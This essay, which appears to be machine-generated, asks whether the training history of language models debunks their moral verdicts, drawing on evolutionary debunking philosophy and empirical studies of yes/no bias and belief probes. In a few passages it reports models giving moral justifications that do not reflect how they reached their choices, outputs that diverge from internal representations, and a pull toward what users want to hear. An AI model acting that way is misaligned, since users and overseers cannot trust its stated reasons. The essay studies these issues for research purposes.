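# Do the origins of a language model's moral verdicts undermine them?

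## What a debunking argument is and how language models come to give moral verdicts

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its support once we learn where it came from. Philosophers have made such arguments against religion and political doctrine, and for the past two decades they have debated whether evolution debunks morality, on the grounds that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs and has nothing to do with what is right. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce moral verdicts too. They usually answer when asked whether an act, a person or a policy is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Their answers also have a causal history, or genealogy, which includes an enormous body of human writing and then several rounds of training by the company that built the model. The question is whether this history takes away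 our reason to trust the answers.

The philosopher Richard Joyce published the standard example in 2006, and Sinclair quotes it in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Suppose one pill makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. After years of believing that he lost, you discover that somebody once slipped you the second pill. The discovery does not show that your belief is false, and Napoleon did in fact lose, but you can no longer be as confident of it. Joyce puts the belief on "the dubious list", though evidence from a history book could take it off. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), which asks what debunking arguments mean for training AI systems, retells the story with a belief that baobab trees are native to Australia.

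Epistemologists call this kind of damage undercutting. Evidence undercuts a belief when it removes the reason for holding it, and refutes a belief when it shows the belief to be false. News of the pill only undercuts the belief that Napoleon lost, whereas a letter from Wellington conceding the battle would help to refute it.

### The parts of the argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

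- *Causal premise.* X explains S's belief that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X is an off-track process.
- *Conclusion.* S's belief that p is unjustified.

An influence on a verdict is off track if it would push the verdict the same way whether or not the verdict were true. Deciding what to believe by flipping a coin is the extreme case. Most off-track influences are less random. Kahane's example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much. Philosophers dispute exactly which version of this idea the debunking argument needs.

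The causal premise requires an off-track cause to explain so much of a belief that it leaves no room for anything that tracks the truth. Merely having an off-track cause is not enough, because every belief has one somewhere in its past. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but nobody doubts relativity for that reason. Kahane also discusses a medical speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if the disease first gave Marx the idea, he may later have found good reasons for it, and those reasons may be why he kept believing it. Anyone who dismisses the theory because of the diagnosis has confused a cause with a reason, a mistake known as the genetic fallacy.

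Kahane argues that the origins of a moral belief can matter because we eventually run out of reasons to give for it. For example, it is hard to find an argument that pain is bad in itself. It just seems so, and many moral beliefs ultimately rest on seemings of this kind, which philosophers call intuitions. If the origin of an intuition discredits it, the belief may have no other support.

Even a successful debunking argument shows only that someone is not justified in believing p, and leaves open whether p is true. It doesn't establish the opposite of p either, since belief in the opposite may have equally dubious origins. If we learn that a model calls euthanasia permissible only because the people who rated its answers thought so, we lose one reason to trust its verdict, if we had one, but we learn nothing about whether euthanasia is permissible.

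A language model may have no beliefs, in which case it is odd to call its beliefs unjustified. The debunking argument still applies, because its conclusion can instead be about whether someone who reads the model's verdict is justified in relying on it.

A vindicating genealogy is a causal history that gives reason to trust a verdict, and a debunker has to rule one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* gives the belief in equal human dignity as a possible example, since people may hold it because they grasped that human beings have such dignity. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares this with mathematics, where a purely causal explanation of competent people's beliefs would leave out that they have understood something.

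### Four human versions

Debunking arguments can be local or global. A local argument undermines only some moral judgements, while a global argument challenges all of them.

Joyce's own argument is global, covering all moral beliefs. Sinclair explains it by comparing moral judgement with our ability to think about boulders, which plausibly evolved in part because it kept our ancestors informed about where the boulders were. On Joyce's account, the capacity for moral judgement evolved because it encouraged people to cooperate. Our best explanation of why human beings have moral beliefs therefore does not assume that any of them is true, and Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for holding them. This leaves a gap, because an evolved capacity does not by itself explain each particular judgement that people make with it. Joyce closes the gap by changing the pill example. The new pill makes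 you form beliefs about Napoleon, but chance events in your surroundings determine which ones, and you would still have reason to distrust them.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, also makes a global argument, but her target is realism, a theory about what moral truth is. Realists hold that at least some moral truths are independent of anyone's attitudes, so some things would be right or wrong even if everybody, after full reflection, felt otherwise. In Street's example, Hitler's depravity depended on what he valued, but a realist holds that it did not depend on what he or anyone else thought of those values.

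Street begins with the evidence that selection has shaped what we value. People nearly everywhere judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Hardly anyone judges the reverse, and a creature that did would leave few descendants. Had we evolved more like lions, males might have felt that they ought to kill other males' cubs. Realists, who think moral truths are independent of what we value, must explain how these pressures relate to those truths. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer, and we would reach the truth only by luck. Street argues that reflection can't fix this, because we reflect by testing some of our values against others, and selection has shaped them all. Realists could instead say that our ancestors flourished because they could perceive moral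 truths, but Street thinks this is a poor scientific hypothesis. Ancestors who felt that they ought to feed their children fed them, and the children lived, which explains why the feeling became common without assuming that it was true.

Joyce accepts the sceptical result about morality and suggests that we may keep moral talk as a useful fiction. Street finds general scepticism about value incredible and gives up realism to avoid it. Kahane holds that debunking arguments presuppose realism, since a process can be off track only if there are independent truths to track. But Sinclair thinks they need only assume that moral judgements are the sort of thing that can be justified.

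Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have more limited aims. They rely most on two imaginary cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it on to a track where it will kill one, and most people think that you may. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people think that you may not. Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant’s Soul*, explains the difference by emotion. He argues that our ancestors lived with close-range violence and evolved an alarmed response to it, but that killing with a railway switch is too recent for us to have evolved a similar response. He concludes that the intuition about the footbridge reflects a "contingent, nonmoral feature of our evolutionary history". Singer, as quoted by Kahane, says that it has no moral importance whether a way of killing someone was possible a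 million years ago. Greene treats our taste for retribution in the same way. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, summarises Greene as recommending elsewhere that we trust conscious reasoning over automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar.

Greene also has a method that will be useful for language models. In his example, your friend Alice goes on scores of dates and always gives reasons for her opinion of the man, such as that he was witty or self-absorbed. You then notice that she liked every man who was at least six foot four and nobody shorter. You can conclude that her reasons are rationalizations without examining each one, if you have a factor that predicts her judgements and an argument that this factor has no plausible connection with the reasons she gives.

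Local debunking arguments are hard to confine to their targets. Singer and Greene think that their argument favours judgements based on the overall good, which they do not regard as products of the same evolved alarm. Kahane doubts this, because if our concern for relatives and friends is suspect because it evolved, then so is the impartial concern we reach by extending it. He gives the example of a man who spends his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone objects that there is nothing special about his backyard, and that if he is to count any grass he should count all the grass in the world. The objection is consistent, but it gives no one a reason to count grass. Greene sees the danger too, and asks whether he should feel uneasy about loving his own children more than other people's. Anyone who debunks one of a model's verdicts and replaces it with another has the same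 problem, because the origins of the replacement can be questioned too.

### How a language model gets its moral dispositions

All four philosophers rely on events that nobody recorded. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* collects empirical and theoretical reasons to doubt the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce use, and Kahane concedes that the stories in the local arguments are far from secure. The causal premise is much better supported for a language model. Its developers have records of what they trained it on, and some of them publish how they trained it. An experimenter with enough computing power can also train a model again with one part of the process changed, which nobody can do with the human species.

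We usually need to explain a moral disposition, which is a model's stable tendency to give verdicts of a certain kind across different wordings and cases. These dispositions form over several stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers gather text from web crawls, books and articles, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes, and divide it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose the text includes the sentence "She never forgave him for stealing from their mother." After the word "for", the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make "stealing" slightly more probable in future. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model,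 which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Although nobody has labelled anything right or wrong in this process, researchers can identify moral categories in the internal activity of language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests on this basis that a model can acquire moral abstractions through statistical learning alone.

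The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers collect example requests with good responses and train the model to respond in the same way. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the purpose as teaching the model to follow instructions in the desired format and style. Writing the examples sometimes requires moral judgment too. Someone writing a response to "Should I tell my sister that her husband is cheating?" has to decide whether it should take a side and, if so, which one.

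The next stage is preference training, in which people compare several responses to one request and mark which they prefer. *Large Language Models* (2026) outlines one common procedure, in which developers train a reward model on these comparisons to predict what raters would prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce responses that score highly. Another method, direct preference optimization, uses no reward model. Each training example consists of a request *q*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, and training raises the probability of *y*⁺ given *q* relative to that of *y*⁻.

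Some developers also write down the principles they want a model to follow. Human raters can work from these principles, or another model can use them to score and rewrite responses. One sentence about, say, when to respect a user's privacy can therefore affect many answers.

The later stages use far less text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two openly documented models. SmolLM3 was trained on about 11.2 trillion tokens before these stages and 37.5 billion during them, or about 0.3% as many. For the Olmo 3 models, the figures are roughly 6.1 trillion and 45 billion, or about 0.7%.

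Most of a model's training text is used in pretraining, but the smaller amounts used in later stages can still strongly affect its verdicts. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances through those later stages and found that instruction tuning largely set them. Preference training on widely used datasets then changed them little, because the preferred and rejected responses in those datasets expressed similar values. When the researchers built preference data in which the paired responses expressed very different values, preference training overrode the stances set by instruction tuning.

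Moral truth is not part of the training target at any stage. Pretraining rewards a match with what people wrote, and the later stages reward a match with what demonstrators, raters or drafters of principles wanted. This alone does not settle the epistemic premise. Geographical truth is not part of the training target either, yet models can name the capital of France because most of the people who wrote about France knew it. Whether a model's moral verdicts are off track depends on whether the moral judgments of the people behind the text and the ratings tracked the truth, and on how training changed what those people passed on.

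### Inherited and added influences

An influence can reach a model's verdict by two routes. An inherited influence first acted on the people who wrote the text, and the model picked it up by learning to write as they did. If Greene is right about the footbridge, the alarm that evolution gave humans has shaped millions of sentences about pushing, stabbing and strangling, and a model trained on those sentences may reproduce the verdict without having the alarm. An added influence comes in through the training itself, from the demonstrations a company chose, the tastes of its raters and the wording of its principles.

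Whether an influence was inherited or added affects whom a debunking argument applies to. If an inherited influence debunks a model's verdict, the same argument counts against people who hold that verdict for the same reason. If an added influence debunks it, people may be unaffected, since they can have good grounds for a verdict that the model reached on bad ones. Inheritance also limits what agreement between models and people can show. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's point that we would all share an attitude with an evolutionary explanation even if it were not justified, so the fact that we share it is no evidence that it is justified. Much the same applies to a model that repeats a verdict it learned from us, so its agreement should not count as further evidence for the verdict.

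These routes overlap. Raters have an evolutionary and cultural past too, so a bias common to humans can enter through both the text and the ratings. The reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that it carries over value biases from that training. Assistant-style data can also enter pretraining. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining mixture that includes a dataset in the style of instruction tuning, so even a base model may have been trained on some assistant-like text.

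Language models don't simply copy the moral judgments they inherit from people, either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave language models 116 short moral scenarios that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already judged. Each company's larger and more capable models gave answers further from the human ones. That result alone does not show whether pretraining or later training caused the shift, or whether the shift was towards the truth or away from it.

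The reasons a model gives for a verdict are a poor guide to how it reached that verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some gave justifications typical of a high stage of moral development for choices typical of a low one. The paper hypothesizes that alignment training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". If that is right, a model's explanations deserve little weight, as with Alice's remarks about wit.

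### The steps, on one invented verdict

Suppose a user says that a friend slightly padded an insurance claim, and a model answers that it is wrong to report a friend's minor fraud. Finding out whether the origins of this verdict undermine it would require roughly the following steps.

1. Check that the model has a stable verdict at all. Reword the story, reverse the order of the options, and tell it from the friend's side. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that shifts in point of view, and still more the way in which a prompt asks for a verdict, changed whom models blamed, although no moral evidence had changed.
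2. Decide what kind of thing the verdict is. It might resemble an intuition about friendship, or a belief that also guides the model's other answers, or it might be no more than a pattern of output.
3. Trace it to a stage of training. See whether the base model already sides with the friend, or whether this begins with instruction tuning or preference training.
4. Ask whether that origin has anything to do with moral truth. Loyalty that people feel only because it helped their ancestors to reproduce is a candidate for debunking. Experience of what informing does to a friendship might not be.
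5. Test the main suspects by experiment: human partiality passed on through imitation, a skew towards English-language and Western text, the raters and their instructions, and a pull towards what the user wants to hear. For the last of these, mention that the user has already reported the friend and see whether reporting becomes permissible.
6. Look for origins that would support the verdict. Perhaps writers in many traditions reached it separately, after thinking about the insurer's losses as well as the friend's trust.
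7. Decide what the verdict is still good for. It may be worthless as evidence that reporting is wrong and still be a fair prediction of what many people would say.
8. Correct the disposition if it needs correcting, without adding a new distortion. A developer who trains the model on hundreds of examples in which people do report their friends may end up with one that recommends informing on anybody for anything.

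## Checking that the model has a stable verdict at all

A causal premise about a model's verdict assumes that the model has one. Suppose someone asks the model from the insurance example, "Do you approve of reporting your friend?" and it answers "no". In a new conversation, someone asks, "Do you oppose reporting your friend?" and it answers "no" again. As verdicts on reporting, the two answers contradict each other, and all they share is the word "no". Anyone who saw only the first answer might plausibly trace it to human loyalty or to the raters' tastes, but they would be explaining a verdict that the model doesn't have.

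A response-form bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its wording, label or printed position, independently of the model's view of the case. People tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, but language models do not necessarily do the same. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) put questions about legal texts to five models and found that they leaned towards "no" in English. Four of the five did so even when "no" signalled agreement, as in "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

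### Separating the stance from the form of the answer

Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that models often answer a moral question and its opposite with the same word. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested what causes this. A model may answer "yes" because of its moral verdict, because it favors the word, or because of where the option is printed, and a single question cannot show which. Huang put twenty dilemmas, on subjects such as sacrificing one person for others and assisted dying, to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models were run in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings. There were 1.35 million trials in all, each in a fresh conversation. The main results cover eighteen dilemmas, because some models refused to discuss the other two.

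The basic unit is a pair of questions that pose the same decision but reverse one feature of the answer. Take reporting the friend as the course of action. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses reporting when "yes" endorses it ("Do you approve?"), and *p*₋ the probability that it endorses reporting when "no" endorses it ("Do you oppose?"). Then:

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

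Here *z* estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against reporting) to +1 (always for it), and *b* measures its bias toward answering "no" or "yes", from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

Suppose *p*₊ = 0.9 and *p*₋ = 0.3, so *z* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6. The model says "yes" to approving 90% of the time and "yes" to opposing 70% of the time, so it leans slightly towards reporting and heavily towards "yes". Its average support for reporting is 0.6, which its lean towards "yes" raises by 0.3 in the approve question and lowers by 0.3 in the oppose question. An experimenter who asked only one of the questions would have found either 90% approval or 70% opposition, depending on which one they asked.

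The same arithmetic works for any feature that an experimenter can reverse. Huang also swapped the order of the options ("yes or no" and "no or yes"), which separates a model's bias toward a word from its bias toward a position. To separate the word from the verdict, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters ("A" for yes, "B" for no) and varied which letter meant which. If a model still affirms too often, whatever the question proposes, Huang calls the remaining bias "verdict attachment".

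Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest apparent bias, a contrast of −0.91 with "yes" printed first. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the last option accounted for the other −0.21. Printing "no" first would therefore have roughly halved the contrast, to about −0.48, with no change in the model. Its verdict attachment was close to zero.

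GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning would have passed a simple flip test, since its contrast was −0.08, with a margin of error that included zero. But with letters in place of "yes" and "no", its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of any configuration. Digits and plus and minus signs gave similar figures. Huang concludes that the usual audit passes models whose main bias it cannot detect.

Luna's +0.42 depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. Huang's main method changes only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". In a further experiment, Huang reworded the whole question to propose the opposite action, and Luna's attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Its yes/no answers now showed a pull of −0.29 towards "no", where there had been almost none. Sonnet 4.5 was as biased as before, at −0.96, so its bias appears under both methods. Luna's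 +0.42 may reflect how it handles the words "approve" and "oppose" more than a general tendency to affirm.

Letting a model reason first helps only sometimes. It brought Sonnet 4.5's contrast down to −0.22 but left Luna's about the same. Some models also hardly reasoned when allowed to. Sonnet 5 on its low setting, for example, produced no reasoning in 99% of calls.

### Asking without "yes" and "no"

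If the answer format causes the trouble, an experimenter can try to avoid that format. Huang had each model rate how acceptable each course of action was, on scales that differed in length, direction and wording. The stance, θ, is the average rating of one course minus the average rating of its alternative, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. A model that gives reporting the friend 0.7 and keeping quiet 0.4 has a θ of 0.3. θ can range from −1 to 1, and it typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms of the rating question, depending on the configuration. Ratings have biases too, but these are small compared with a pull of 0.9.

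Huang also told the models they must decide, and had them state a course of action in their own words. Two other models, from different companies, then classified the replies. Both classified 97.5% of the 23,035 replies as committing to one side. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and never assigned a reply to opposite sides. In the median configuration, the free-text decisions correlated with the ratings across the dilemmas at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

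Free-text answers also depend on whether the model is told to reach a verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when told to choose a verdict and then explain it, but in only 9.2% when given just the post, with no instructions. In the second condition, about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict and mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. A person can likewise think a friend behaved badly and not say so until asked. Researchers should therefore require a verdict when they study the model's judgement, but not when they study what users hear.

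### Close calls

Response-form biases are easiest to see where a model is nearly undecided. Huang models this with the formula

*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

in which *m* is the strength of the pull, *s* is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. Take a model with *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2. On a dilemma where θ = 0, its two probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, so *b* is 0.64. On one where θ = 0.9 they are 0.998 and 0.953, and *b* shrinks to 0.045. The model is exactly as susceptible as before, but its mind is made up.

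A test that contains only easy cases will therefore make almost any model look reliable. The Reddit study shows the same pattern. Edits to the story changed the model's verdict 54% of the time when the original verdict was that nobody was at fault, compared with 9% when it was that the other person was at fault. If a debunker picks a contested case because it is interesting, the model's verdict on it is probably fragile.

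### Two published findings that depended on the prompt

In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Takemoto gave language models similar choices and reported preferences such as saving humans over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the result for one model, LLaMa2-7B-chat, and then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Nearly all of its preferences reversed, and it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no usable answer.

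Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in how the scenarios were generated. In roughly three quarters of the relevant scenarios, choosing Case 1 meant saving the larger group, so a model that always picked Case 1 would have seemed to prefer saving more lives. A similar imbalance would have made it seem to prefer pets to people. When they balanced the options, several apparent preferences disappeared.

They then tried sixteen versions of the prompt on four models, all now old. The most consistent, LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct, gave the same answer to all sixteen in only 12.61% of scenarios, and they concluded that such models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. But this is a harsh standard, because a model that independently gave its usual answer 90% of the time would give the same answer to all sixteen prompts in fewer than one scenario in five. This model's answers also changed only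 16% of the time on average when the two sides of a scenario differed only in species, compared with 70% when they differed only in gender. Plausibly, it was disposed to save humans over pets but had no real disposition to favor either men or women.

The other finding concerns models that reason before they answer. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that one of these, OpenAI's o1-mini, was more willing than the non-reasoning GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for five, and they called this a "utilitarian turn". Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four OpenAI models and more wordings. The original prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time, and otherwise refused or evaded the question, so its low rate of "yes" answers was not good evidence of a principled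 objection. It said "yes" every time when Himmelreich described the case instead of naming it, and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, which left the reasoning models almost no room to say "yes" more often.

The models still differed on the footbridge case. When the prompt described the case, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 endorsed pushing the man 71% and 43% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. Yet the highest figure, 92%, came from GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, when the question was whether pushing was permissible. Someone can think an act permissible and still advise against it, so this answer may be consistent with the "no" that GPT-4o-mini gave to "Should I push?", although Himmelreich treats the two wordings as equivalent. GPT-4o-mini's trolley answers are harder to defend, because it kept saying "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed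 what "yes" and "no" meant.

### Which checks to run

The table applies these lessons to the verdict about the friend. The checks need only a few hundred calls to a model.

| Check | What to do | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Send the same prompt about fifteen times, each in a new conversation | The model contradicts itself before anything has changed |
| Opposite questions | Ask about approving and opposing, then about reporting and keeping quiet | *b* is large beside *z*, or the two ways of reversing the question disagree |
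| Order and labels | Swap the printed order, then use letters or digits | The choice follows the label or the place |
| Free text | Require a decision in the model's own words, and allow the classifier to record "no commitment" | The decision contradicts the yes/no answer, or there is none |
| Refusals | Count them separately from "no" | An apparent moral objection consists mostly of refusals |
| Time | Repeat some of the prompts weeks later | The answers have shifted under the same model name |

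The first check is to give the model the same case more than once, because the rate at which its verdict changes is the baseline for the other checks. In the Reddit study, verdicts changed on 4% to 13% of unchanged posts, depending on the model. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range for repetition alone, but retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

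Checking whether verdicts are stable over time matters because companies can change the software around a model without renaming it. GPT-4o's "yes" rate on the original trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days. Huang compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven weeks apart and found that its order effect had halved while its yes/no contrast had not changed, so stability on one measure is weak evidence of stability on others. Querying the model directly is also safer than going through a developer tool. One tool that Huang inspected put 17,766 characters of software engineering instructions before every moral dilemma.

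Some changes to a scenario should change the verdict, since a verdict that no fact could shift would be worthless, however stable. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, averaged 60 answers per scenario over different wordings and option orders, which removes much of the response-form bias, and then altered the story. Nearly all of their 22 models became more willing to break a moral rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points, when the story spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the suffering vividly or replaced strangers with family. Which changes should matter is partly a moral question, so the experimenter should settle it before looking at the answers. A separate test is needed for whether the user's own wishes change the verdict.

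### What a failed check discredits

A bias towards the word "no" doesn't track moral truth. If this bias explains a model's answer, we can debunk the answer without a theory of evolution or a record of the model's training.

This bias may undermine only the yes/no answers, however. Sonnet 4.5 had the worst yes/no bias in Huang's study, but its free-text decisions correlated with its ratings at 0.84, close to the median for all the models. It had fairly stable leanings despite its unreliable yes/no answers, and one can still ask where those leanings came from. But the correlation shows only that the two methods rank the dilemmas similarly. They may still disagree about a particular case near the middle, so anyone who wants to debunk one verdict has to check that verdict. If the ratings, the free text and the balanced questions all give results near zero or favor different sides, the model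 has no stance whose origin could be traced.

GPT-4o's 14% on the trolley came mostly from refusals, so searching for the origin of its supposed objection to pulling the lever would have been a waste of time. Its opposition to pushing the man off the footbridge is a much better candidate for such a search, because it held in all four of Himmelreich's main wordings. But "yes" never meant leaving the man alone in those four, so the model should be asked a question where it does before anyone tries to explain the verdict.

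## Deciding whether the output is an intuition, a belief or a behaviour

Suppose a model passes these checks and, however we phrase the question, gives the verdict that it is wrong to report a friend who padded an insurance claim. A debunking argument takes away a verdict's justification, so it applies only to something that can be justified. If a thermometer reads ten degrees too high, its reading is inaccurate rather than unjustified, though the belief of a person who trusts it can be unjustified.

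The model's verdict might be an intuition, meaning that reporting the friend seems wrong to it without any reasoning. It might be a belief, a state that represents reporting as wrong and guides other answers, such as the model's advice on writing to the insurer. Or it might be mere behaviour, a sentence the model produces without any such state, perhaps because it is playing a character who would say that.

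### Four tests for a belief

A system can contain information without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, but it is doubtful that the dictionary knows anything. A model could likewise contain a great deal of information about what people call wrong without having a moral view of its own.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests for whether a state inside a model works like a belief. They look inside because the usual ways of finding out what people believe, such as offering them bets, work badly on a model, which can't be paid if it wins. But researchers can read and change every number in the model. They often use a probe, a small separate program trained to classify the sentence the model is processing as true or false from the model's internal activity.

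- *Accuracy.* The state should mark true claims as true and false claims as false, at least on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence.* It should survive rephrasing and respect logic. A state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- *Uniformity.* It should work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
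- *Use.* The model should rely on it in producing its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for the rain, and researchers then alter the state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state.

A state can pass each test to varying degrees. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four tests. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering the state reliably changed what they did. Coherence was moderate, and probes trained on varied data found a state that worked across subjects. These results are decent evidence that models have something like beliefs.

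The accuracy of moral beliefs is much harder to test, because researchers need to know the right answers. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude unsettled claims, which rules out much of philosophy. Researchers could use moral claims that almost everyone accepts, such as "it is wrong to torture children for fun". But Joyce denies that we are justified in believing even these, so an argument against him can't use them as the right answers.

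Even if we accept the answer key, a probe that does well on easy moral cases might be detecting what is wrong, what Westerners call wrong, or what raters marked down, and a debunker needs to know which. Herrmann and Levinstein note that on any set of settled claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and believed by most Westerners. Researchers could use cases where Westerners and the raters disagree to tell their opinions apart, but to tell either from the truth, they would need to know who is right. Probes have misled researchers in this way before. One set of probes scored over 80% on common facts, but fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not".

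The other tests don't require knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't hold that it is both even and odd. In the same way, a model that represents reporting the friend as wrong should not also represent it as permissible. The uniformity test suggests a way around the problem with accuracy. Researchers could train a probe on geography and arithmetic, then apply it to moral sentences. If the probe sorted them coherently, and if altering the state it detects changed the model's advice, the model would be treating "reporting your friend is wrong" much as it treats "Paris is in France". This would be good evidence that the model believes the moral claim, though not that the claim is true. The experiment might fail for technical reasons, however, since Marks and Tegmark found that the state marking truth differed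 even between positive and negative sentences about cities.

### Moral categories inside models

It is easier to find a moral category inside a model than a moral belief. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looked for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five categories of a psychological theory called moral foundations theory, in 14 models. For each category the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over scenarios on that theme and subtracted its average over contrasting scenarios. The result is a direction, **v**, in the space of possible internal states. These directions also helped to separate Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same categories. The researchers then changed the model's internal state **h** while it was answering:

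**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Here α sets the strength of the push. The model's moral answers shifted predictably, so these directions pass something like the test of use.

But a direction for loyalty does not necessarily represent disloyalty as wrong. You can recognise that a story is about loyalty and have no opinion on who behaved well. Strengthening the theme may change the verdict only by drawing more attention to loyalty. To find the belief, researchers would need a state that differs between "reporting him is wrong" and "reporting him is fine" when the story and its themes stay the same.

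The wording of a case also affects which internal features are prominent. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one small model 54 moral prompts and used a tool that lists its active neurons, each with an AI-written description. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, whatever the kind of prompt. But the highest-ranked of these neurons was typically third on trolley problems and ninth on other dilemmas and role-playing scenarios. Some other high-ranking neurons had descriptions that matched the setting, such as the mechanism for diverting the trolley.

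Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's surface vocabulary selects a family of features, and that the model then answers within that frame. If so, morally irrelevant words could decide a verdict, which would make them an off-track influence. This is only a hypothesis so far, because the study observed the neurons without changing any of them. A high-ranking neuron can have little effect on the answer, and the 5% with ethical labels may account for much of the effect.

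A model's output can also differ from what it represents internally. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B. In later layers, the information was lost or became harder to read, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model failed to compute the right one. A model might similarly represent the friend's fraud as wrong and still reassure the user about it. In that case, debunking the reassurance would not debunk the internal representation.

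### Principles and cases

Someone who believes in a moral principle should normally apply it, but models often don't, according to 2024 work by Nunes and colleagues cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They found gaps between the abstract principles that models endorsed and the models' judgements of concrete cases, and called this "moral hypocrisy". Dasdan and colleagues cite a similar result by Jotautaite and colleagues, who found that models reasoned inconsistently about morality although their value preferences were stable.

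A gap between a model's stated principles and its behaviour does not prove that the model believes nothing, since people also act against their beliefs. Some gaps are only apparent. A model can consistently say that fraud is wrong and that you shouldn't report your friend for it, because the second claim is about reporting. The inconsistency is harder to explain away if a model says friendship makes no difference to whether you should report fraud, then tells users to report strangers but not friends.

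In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) ask models to choose between two profiles that differ in several graded attributes, then compare each model's choices with the attribute it reports as mattering most. A moral version could use frauds that differ in the sum of money, the victim and the closeness of the friend. If the model reports that the money mattered most but its choices depend most on how close the friend is, its stated principle does not produce its verdicts.

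When there is this kind of gap between a model's principle and its verdict, the debunker has two dispositions to explain. The model might have learned the principle from its developer's written guidelines and the verdict from thousands of advice columns, so an argument that debunks one would not automatically count against the other.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Some philosophers think beliefs are dispositions to act, feel and think in certain ways, not things to be found inside the head. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, holds that believing plaid dungarees are hideous is just being disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing them, think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair, and so on. Being an extravert similarly consists in how you tend to act and feel, whatever your brain is like underneath.

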